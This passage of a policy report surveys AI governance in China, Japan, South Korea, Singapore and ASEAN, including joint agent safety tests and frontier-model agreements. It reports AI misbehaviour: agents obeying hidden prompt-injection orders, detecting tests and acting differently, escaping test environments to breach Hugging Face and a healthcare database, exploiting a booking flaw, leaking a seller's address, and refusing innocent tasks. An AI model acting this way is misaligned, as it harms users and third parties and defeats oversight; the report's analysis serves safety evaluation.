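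The main provision for companies is that they "shall cooperate" with government measures, in the words of Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. The outline also states the government's aim of making Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. Legislators expected the act to apply to foreign companies too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, but the act gives the government no way to punish a company that refuses to cooperate.

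In January 2026, when other governments were blocking or investigating Grok, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve the chatbot's safeguards. Companies in Japan often follow official advice to protect their reputation and their relations with ministries. Large foreign firms with Japanese customers have similar reasons to comply, but a small foreign developer with no office in Japan has far fewer.

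Japan's other laws still apply to AI. In June 2023 its privacy commission warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent, two years before the country had an AI law.

### The three systems compared

| | China | South Korea (frontier duties) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Offering a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion | 10^26 training operations, cutting-edge technology and significant risk | Doing AI business in Japan |
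| What the company must show | Test results on content, training data and user protection | Its own risk assessments, measures to reduce risk, and incident handling | Nothing fixed; cooperation on request |
| To whom | The internet regulator, before launch | The science ministry | The government, if it asks |
| What follows a breach | Correction, suspension, and penalties under other laws | An order to stop or correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Guidance and advice |

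China's system is the strictest in operation, and more than a thousand services have passed through it. South Korea's rules are better aimed at dangerous models because they cover a system's risks regardless of what it says about politics, but the ministry may not yet have applied them to anyone. The Chinese assessment could miss the danger in a model that is harmless in conversation but very good at breaking into computer networks. The Korean rules would require the developer to look for that danger if the model met all three conditions.

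### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also trying to shape the rules abroad. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), along with a 13-point plan for AI development and governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

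Indonesia, Malaysia and Laos were among the first signatories, as were Brazil and South Africa. Brunei and Vietnam signed on 31 July, so at least five of ASEAN's 11 members have joined. India stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

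The organisation appeals to developing countries partly because it offers practical benefits. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports plans for about 5,000 training opportunities through centres linked to ASEAN, the African Union and other groups, and describes China's open-weight models as the main attraction. Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 just before the July conference. The model performed close to the best American models at a much lower price.

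Developing countries also want a say in rules written mostly by richer countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system.

In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová notes that little is known about the organization's functions and funding, and suspects that it mostly repackages work China already does with individual countries. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, expects the organization to make state control of information seem normal. Chatham House says China's promise to keep AI under human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

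Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models than through WAICO's documents. A ministry that builds services on a Chinese model also inherits the refusals the developer trained into it. Some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, so shared safety testing could be one of the most useful things WAICO does. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement mentions cooperation and healthy development, but not model testing or any power to make binding rules.

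Membership may also be worth less if China restricts foreign access to its best models. Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. If Beijing restricted those downloads, members could keep the open models they already had, but they would need China's permission for newer ones.

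## 2025 to 2026: Singapore and its partners turn to frontier models and agents

Unlike China, Singapore has no frontier developers of its own to impose duties on. Until 2025 its guidance dealt mostly with privacy, fairness and accuracy, and ASEAN's expanded guide covered loss of control only on a single page of future concerns. In April 2025 Singapore began working on the risk that AI systems might act against the wishes of the people running them. It did so through research meetings, joint tests with other governments, guidance on AI agents and, by late 2026, diplomacy.

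### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) groups the resulting priorities into three areas.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and severe the harm from an AI system could be, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it to do that and checking that it does. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. The areas overlap because the same safeguard can fall under different areas depending on what counts as part of the system. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it is part of the product, and to control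 if it is an outside check on the model.

Risk assessment includes the possibility that people lose control of an AI system altogether, which Singapore's own frameworks had barely addressed. Song and colleagues also call for research on technical "red lines", levels of capability or risk that should trigger action.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The argument for cooperation was that some safety research gives nobody a competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share information on aviation safety even though they are rivals, because a crash harms the whole industry.

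Contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. The document excludes policy research, so it doesn't address who should enforce a red line. Its main value is that American and Chinese scientists put their names to the same list of problems.

### Joint tests, from conversations to agents

Singapore also tests models with other governments through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

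One of its early exercises tested conversations in several languages. Singapore worked on it with Japan to make language models safer in different languages, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The models passed about 99 per cent of the tests in their best categories. They did worst against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

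The network then tested agents and published the results on 17 July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in detail. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. Britain led the cybersecurity tests, in which testers ran hacking benchmarks on two open models to learn which details of the set-up affect the scores. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

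For Singapore's part, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The models could use simulated tools, so a mistake had no effect outside the test. The tasks were of three types:

| Type of task | Example | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
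| Innocent request, but the material contains a hostile instruction | Read a file with a hidden order to send the user's money to a stranger | Do the task and ignore the hidden order |
| Innocent request with a risk the user has missed | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password, or ask first |

The larger, closed-weight model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, with a range of 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35 per cent. The best of these agent results was lower than the result for the worst category in the earlier conversation tests, though the two exercises used different models and subjects.

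These figures overstate the danger because they include harmless failures. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request, or if it could not work out how to use its tools when the request was innocent but risky. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks because they could not carry them out. A pass rate of 23 per cent therefore does not mean that the agent did something harmful in the other 77 per cent of cases. More capable agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but they would also be better at completing harmful tasks.

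English had slightly higher pass rates overall, but only because of the larger model, and there was no consistent pattern across languages. A pass rate of 40 per cent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, before counting any translation mistakes, so small gaps between languages mean little. The tests also can't show whether agents are less safe in Southeast Asia's own languages, as Singapore's red-teaming exercises suggested for chatbots, because none of the nine languages tested was Malay, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese or Filipino.

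Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and the testers compared their judgements with those of human markers. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question, people marked it as a failure, but some of the AI judges passed it. Most firms in Singapore's assurance pilot had relied on AI judges, and these results suggest that such judges need closer checking when they assess agents.

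Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a test. One agent, asked to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number, did so but warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

### ASEAN's AI safety network

Singapore was the only ASEAN member in those tests, but the region now has its own ASEAN AI Safety Network, which its leaders declared on 26 October 2025. They said they aimed to unlock AI's potential while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had made the network one of its economic priorities, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

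The ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and non-binding. It is meant to support ASEAN's digital officials and their AI governance working group by pooling expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes plans for a secretariat, a governing council and work with outside partners. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

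The international network connects public bodies that already have staff and software for testing models, while the ASEAN network, despite its similar name, is mainly a way for officials to learn from each other. Most ASEAN members would probably have to set up a testing body before they could do more.

Japan may provide outside help. A cooperation text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the ASEAN network among the channels for joint work on AI safety. In November 2026 Japan also announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026).

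### A framework for AI agents

On 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. IMDA wrote it to supplement the 2020 framework, and the ministry called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)).

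The framework covers all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, whether they build or buy them. Its four main recommendations are to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Suppose our online lender replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up a customer's account, change a repayment date and send emails. It might apply the framework like this:

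| Recommendation | What the lender might do |
|---|---|
| Assess and limit risks in advance | Let the agent postpone a payment by up to 30 days, but not change an interest rate or open other customers' files |
| Make people accountable | Put a named manager in charge of the agent, and require a person's approval before it writes off any debt |
| Use technical controls | Test the agent before launch, log its actions and keep monitoring it |
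| Enable users to act responsibly | Tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, and train the staff who work with it |

The first row shows the main change from the older guidance. Singapore's 2020 framework dealt with how much a person should be involved in a decision. An agent takes too many small actions for a person to approve them all, so limiting what it can do matters more.

Companies can ignore the framework without penalty, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out. If the lender's agent emailed one customer's records to another, the data protection act would apply as it would if a careless employee had sent them.

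The framework is for deployers and does little about an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it in another country, which became the more urgent problem within six months.

### The consensus a year later

In May 2026 a second research meeting in Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries. Most of the Chinese contributors in 2025 had come from universities and research institutes, but in 2026 staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group also took part. An official from India's IT ministry contributed too. Neither year's list of contributors includes a public body from any ASEAN country except Singapore.

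*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), published in July, expresses much more concern than its predecessor. Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, had concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

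Bengio and colleagues therefore added a fourth area, societal resilience, or preparing society for failures and misuse that aren't prevented. It includes patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing reports of serious incidents. On loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, clear red lines, and ways to verify the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

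A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, based partly on information from leading developers. In plain terms, they come to this:

| Stage | Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent has only the access it needs |
| Design | Traceable identity | People can link each action to a particular agent and its owner |
| Design | Auditability | Records allow someone to reconstruct what happened |
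| Testing | Validated deployment | The developer or deployer shows that the agent works before release |
| Testing | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks such as prompt injection |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents do not go wrong together |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Checks continue while the agent is working |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can stop the agent |
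| Operation | Legibility | People can understand what the agent is doing |
| Operation | Human oversight | People keep control of the decisions that matter |

Some of these are established practices in computer security, such as least privilege, which has long applied to human users. Others are still research problems, especially those that involve many agents working together.

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This conclusion is awkward for Singapore, which organised the meeting and has no penalties in its own rules for AI developers. If developers know how to prevent many failures and don't, more research and better guidance will not be enough.

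### Agents break into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Anthropic, Meta and Google soon admitted that their agents had also hacked other organisations (Chee, 2026). In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian healthcare database in June (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*).

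Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, used these incidents to argue for an independent global body to govern AI. Senior Minister K. Shanmugam used them to argue that frontier developers should promptly share information on AI-related cyber incidents.

On 7 October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state and former privacy commissioner, told parliament that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

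A week later Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, cited the Australian case and two smaller ones to explain why companies should test their agents. An agent booking a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. A Meta agent handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. Neither incident required a frontier laboratory or a sophisticated attack, so both were probably more useful warnings for ordinary companies than the Hugging Face break-in.

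### Accredited testers and a starter kit

Ng was speaking on 14 October at the launch of the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*. IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. It extends the starter kit for chatbots and similar applications, and its central idea is to examine both an agent's result and how the agent reached it.

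AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps. Our lender might carry them out as follows, with invented numbers:

1. **Identify the risks.** The lender lists what its agent could do wrong, such as opening the wrong customer's file, granting a postponement it has no authority to grant, or obeying an instruction hidden in a document that a customer uploads.
2. **Design the tests.** It writes 200 requests to postpone a payment. Some are routine, some come from customers with similar names, and some contain hidden instructions.
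3. **Analyse the results and logs.** In 190 cases the customer ends up with the correct new date, a success rate of 95 per cent. But the logs show that in 12 of those 190 the agent first opened another customer's file. Only 178 cases, or 89 per cent, were correct from start to finish.
4. **Monitor and retest.** The lender removes the agent's access to other files and runs the tests again. It keeps checking the logs after launch, and repeats the tests whenever the developer updates the model.

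Testing only the final answers would have missed the 12 privacy violations. However, no regulator checks the lender's results, and the lender decides for itself whether 89 per cent is good enough. The method also depends on complete logs and on the agent behaving the same way in tests as it does with real customers.

Companies can hire outside firms to test their AI. On the same day, Ng named the first five firms accredited under the AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AIDX, PwC and Resaro had already tested applications in the foundation's 2025 pilot. The programme, announced in May, assesses a firm's technical skill, track record, capacity to deliver and finances.

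Accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing, so a firm that can test chatbots may not be qualified to test agents. Hiring an accredited tester is still optional.

IMDA also set up a taskforce of more than 20 experts to help telecoms and media companies defend themselves against attacks that use AI. It is expected to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to

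All of this concerns agents already on sale. Before a frontier model is released, a government needs the developer's cooperation to find out what the model can do. Singapore has sought this cooperation through memorandums of understanding, which set out plans to work together.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected firms. Singapore's cybersecurity agency could do little more than advise companies to patch their software and strengthen their logins. IMDA argued that earlier access would let trusted partners prepare their defences, and on 12 June it signed an agreement with Microsoft (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

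| | Microsoft, 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed for Singapore | IMDA | Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
| Testing | Develop methods together, including for different languages | Technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models |
| Access to frontier models | Explore ways to get it | No priority access to unreleased models |
| Other subjects | Good practice and governance frameworks | Training and responsible adoption |

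Microsoft is an odd partner for this purpose, because it is not among the leading frontier developers. IMDA answered that Microsoft has its own language model and sells access to many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. But selling access to a released model does not give Microsoft the right to share an unreleased one. The British and American testing bodies have similar agreements with Microsoft.

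Singapore's agreement with Anthropic, a leading developer, is modest on access. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. Any organisation, Singaporean or not, can apply to a programme that vets users of Anthropic's cyber capabilities. Sellitto also promised to share information on cyber incidents as quickly as the company responsibly could, which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

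Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and more than 1,500 staff of the government's technology agency use Anthropic's Claude to write code. Singapore also has the second-highest use of Claude of any country relative to its population, at nearly six times the expected rate. These ties could help officials get answers from Anthropic, but they also give the government a financial reason to hope that its tests find nothing alarming.

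### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Wong went further in September. With 21 other leaders and ministers, the prime minister signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) on 21 September. It refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and it makes three demands:

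- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

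The signatories at launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Seven of the countries are outside the West: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The promise of access to evaluation in every region may have been the main attraction for Kenya and South Africa, whose regulators have no mandate to test frontier models.

The United States and China, the two governments with authority over the leading developers, did not sign the Call. No other ASEAN member signed at launch, although at least five had joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization that summer. South Africa signed the Call and joined the organization. The Call remained open for signatures, and 22 countries took part in the follow-up meeting in October.

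The first demand is hard to reconcile with Singapore's domestic policy, because no law there requires developers to test frontier models or admit independent evaluators. Three weeks after Wong signed, Singapore accepted an agreement with Anthropic that provided less access than the Call demands. One explanation is that a small country gains little by imposing such a duty alone, since developers could avoid it, but would benefit if many countries imposed it together.

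Other ministers made the same case that week. Tan told a forum on China that countries with different regulations could still agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). At the UN, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

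### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

On 28 October Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting of leaders to follow up the Call. Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses so that others can avoid repeating them. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then test secure ways to collect and exchange that information, and decide whether to build something larger based on the results. Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the work.

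Wong argued that most of what is known about frontier model safety comes from the developers, but that the businesses and governments using the models also see serious failures. Many of these are near misses that cause no harm and trigger no legal duty to report. If our lender's agent tried to email 5,000 customer records to a stranger and a filter stopped it, the lender might fix the problem and tell nobody. Another lender using the same model could then have the same failure with no filter to stop it.

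The main weakness of Wong's pilot, compared with aviation, is that compulsory reports do not yet supplement its voluntary ones. Airlines' voluntary reports of near misses work alongside compulsory ones, because international rules require states to investigate serious accidents. Singapore has no AI law that compels companies to report, while Vietnam, which does, did not sign the Call at launch. Reports from users would also reveal little about accidents inside a developer's own test environment, where the Hugging Face attack began. For those, the pilot would depend on the developers or the governments that regulate them.

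Singapore took over the ASEAN chair for 2027 at the end of the Manila summit on 17 November 2026, with the theme "deeper integration, wider partnerships", according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Its neighbours also discussed AI risks in Manila, though not always with the same partners in mind. The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026) reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops and who governs it. The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia also asked for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI safeguards. As chair, Singapore can put incident reporting on ASEAN's agenda, but any member can still block it.

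## What has spread abroad by the end of 2026, and through which channels

Supporters of ASEAN's new digital pact expect it to give the region a say in global rules as well as regional ones. Scott's *Southeast Asia’s Digital Frontier*, an article for an American free-market group, argues that the pact gives members "the power to become rule-setters in the global economy". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* also expects ASEAN to help develop the rules for new technologies.

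A country's AI rules can spread abroad when companies apply them everywhere, when other governments copy them, when standards bodies or the United Nations adopt them, or when trade agreements include them. ASEAN and Singapore have had some success with other governments and standards bodies, but almost none in changing what companies do worldwide.

### Why European rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the worldwide reach of EU rules the "Brussels effect". She argues that companies will follow a jurisdiction's rules everywhere, without any other government asking them to, if five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to AI.

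| Condition | EU | ASEAN | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to leave | About 450 million mostly well-off consumers | About 680 million people, under 11 sets of rules | About 6 million people |
| Regulators can enforce the rules | Yes | There is no regional regulator | Yes, but there is no AI law to enforce |
| The rules are strict | Yes | No, the AI guides are voluntary | No, the AI frameworks are voluntary |
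| The people protected cannot easily move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One version of the product is cheaper than several | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Strictness matters because a company that meets the strictest rule has usually met the others too. The last condition is the most interesting for AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer makes $30 million a year in profit in one Southeast Asian country and $3 billion in the EU. The country requires chatbots to refuse requests for fake nudes. The developer can spend $1 million on a filter for local users, and users elsewhere will never notice.

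If the country banned certain data from training, a separate model without that data might cost $500 million. The developer would leave that market rather than spend that much to keep a profit of $30 million. If the EU made the same rule, the developer would comply, and might well sell the new model everywhere to avoid maintaining two.

A small country therefore has the best chance of having an effect abroad with rules that cost little to follow but whose effects are hard to confine to its own territory. One example is a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A developer would find a $5 million test worth doing to keep the $30 million, and any flaw it fixed after the test would be fixed for users everywhere. But neither ASEAN nor Singapore requires such a test.

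In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread, most probably through large American companies with high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so nobody can check that part of the prediction yet.

Governments can also copy another country's law, which requires much less power from the country that wrote it. Vietnam took its risk tiers largely from the EU, and ASEAN took its method from Singapore. Singapore has influence here because it publishes detailed, usable texts early and helps other governments adapt them. In 2024 it launched an AI playbook for small states with Rwanda, through a UN group of more than 100 small countries, but there is little public evidence of which governments have used it. The guidance Singapore spreads this way is voluntary,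 so developers abroad can ignore it, as they can in Singapore.

### Crosswalks and international standards

In October 2023, Singapore and the American standards agency NIST completed the first crosswalk for AI Verify, a table that matches its requirements line by line with those of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), divided into 72 subcategories. Under one "measure" subcategory, a company evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. AI Verify's fairness checks cover the same task, so a company that has done them can reuse its records for an American customer who asks about the NIST framework.

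The AI Verify Foundation also matched its checklist to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. As with quality management standards, an outside auditor certifies a company after checking that it has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risks. The standard does not set a minimum score for any model, so a certified company can still release a dangerous one.

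Crosswalks save companies money, but they are poor evidence of Singapore's influence. Singapore matched its tool to frameworks with far more users, and neither NIST nor ISO had to change anything. Better evidence would be American companies trying to show that their NIST paperwork satisfies AI Verify, but few have a reason to, because AI Verify is voluntary too. Frontier developers tend to seek the international certificate. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

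A country gains more influence by helping to write a standard than by matching a tool to one. ISO and the IEC develop AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42, where each participating country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as America's or China's. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A country that sends experts with a worked-out method can shape the text well before the vote.

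SC 42 is working on a series of standards for testing AI, including parts on red teaming and on assessing systems that generate text. Singapore is contributing to the work on generative AI. Its assurance pilot and starter kits dealt with problems any such standard must address, such as how to write test cases for a particular application and when to trust a language model to judge outputs.

Standards are voluntary, but laws can give them legal weight. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also require members to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist, though it is unclear how far these rules cover AI sold as an online service.

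A testing method that began in Singapore could therefore end up in a frontier developer's legal paperwork in California. But international standards typically take about three years to write, and dozens of countries would have shaped the text by then. Singapore's work has also concentrated on applications such as hospital and bank chatbots, and testing those is a different task from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

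### What ASEAN's digital pact says about AI

All 11 ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in November 2026 (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). DEFA will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, Cepeda reports. Some of its binding commitments are much firmer than others.

ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), which set the aims of the talks, put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics". The goal was to set up ways for regulators to cooperate on standards and regulations as the technology changed, and the negotiators never planned to create duties for AI developers. When the talks ended in May 2026, ASEAN (2026) still listed AI as one of the emerging technologies the agreement covers, alongside subjects such as payments, competition and the movement of skilled workers.

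JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, analysed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement in November 2025, when the text was nearly complete (*ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded*, 2026). It expected the AI provisions to provide for cooperation and the sharing of good practice without binding obligations, partly because most members had no AI law of their own to harmonise.

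The order of the negotiations also suggests that members agreed quickly on AI because they asked little of one another. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, they had largely settled the AI provisions by October 2025, while data flows, personal data protection, digital identity and payments took longer. Those subjects involve existing national laws and regulators.

The pact's firmest clause bans import duties on digital transmissions such as software downloads, as described in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* by techUK, a British industry association. WTO members had a similar moratorium, which lapsed in March 2026. ASEAN's ban is due for review five years after the pact takes effect, according to Scott.

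JETRO expected the pact's data rules to follow RCEP, a 2020 Asia-Pacific trade agreement that lets each government decide for itself which restrictions it needs for a legitimate public policy. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam could then keep their rules on storing data at home. To train one credit model on data from customers in Singapore and Vietnam, our online lender would still have to satisfy both countries' transfer rules. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that members who were ready could open up data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy and national security. A group of members might do this for banking long before all 11 did.

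The pact could even make AI harder to regulate. Scott expects it to protect source code, the instructions that make up a program. Governments include such clauses in trade agreements so that companies don't have to hand over their software to enter a market. But a regulator may need to look inside an AI system to check whether it is safe or discriminates. ERIA's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, a 2025 paper from a research institute in Jakarta, identifies conflicts between these interests in oversight of algorithms, conformity assessments and law enforcement. It notes that recent trade agreements have moved from broad prohibitions to rules with exceptions for regulators.

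The clause's details matter most in Vietnam, whose AI law lets inspectors demand training data and system logs. Neither is source code, so a clause covering only source code would not affect that power. A clause that also covered algorithms might give a foreign developer an argument for refusing. JETRO expected a national security exception that governments could invoke without facing a dispute, which would help an inspector worried about cyberattacks more than one worried about unfair loans.

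| Subject | What members commit to | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on digital transmissions | Not to impose them | Firm, with a review after five years |
| Data flows | Common rules on transfers | JETRO expected wide exceptions |
| Source code | Limits on forced disclosure | JETRO expected a national security exception |
| AI | Cooperation and shared good practice | JETRO expected no binding obligations |
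| Early projects, such as payment links | To work on them together | Members join when they are ready |

Enforcement is another weak point. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that digital trade agreements seldom include dispute settlement, which lets one government formally challenge another. Those that do may limit it to a few clauses, as Singapore's digital pact with Chile, New Zealand and South Korea does. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected the ASEAN pact to rely more on coordination, training and phased deadlines than on formal disputes.

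Some members also have to approve the pact at home. In March 2026 a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify it.

*No to Secret Digital Trade Deals* (2026), by the trade union body ITUC-Asia Pacific, criticises the lack of transparency in governments' negotiations and the absence of any meaningful role for unions, although the agreement will affect people who work through digital platforms. Technology companies saw the draft of ASEAN's 2024 AI guide before it was published, so this is the second time workers' organisations have had less access than they might reasonably expect.

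### How the pact could matter later

The best argument for the pact's importance is that members can add rules to it. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan 2026), a commentary for the Indonesian think tank CSIS, cites cross-border QR-code payments as a model. ASEAN's central banks agreed on a policy framework in 2019, and willing members then linked their systems two countries at a time. The regional scheme grew out of these links, and in 2022 five of the central banks signed a joint initiative to connect their retail payments.

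AI testing could develop in the same way. Singapore has accredited its first testing firms, and Vietnam now requires outside assessments for some high-risk systems. If Vietnam accepted reports from Singapore's accredited testers, a company could use one report in both countries, and Malaysia might join once its bill passed. No government has proposed this, but it would suit Singapore's year as ASEAN chair and give Singapore's methods legal weight abroad for the first time.

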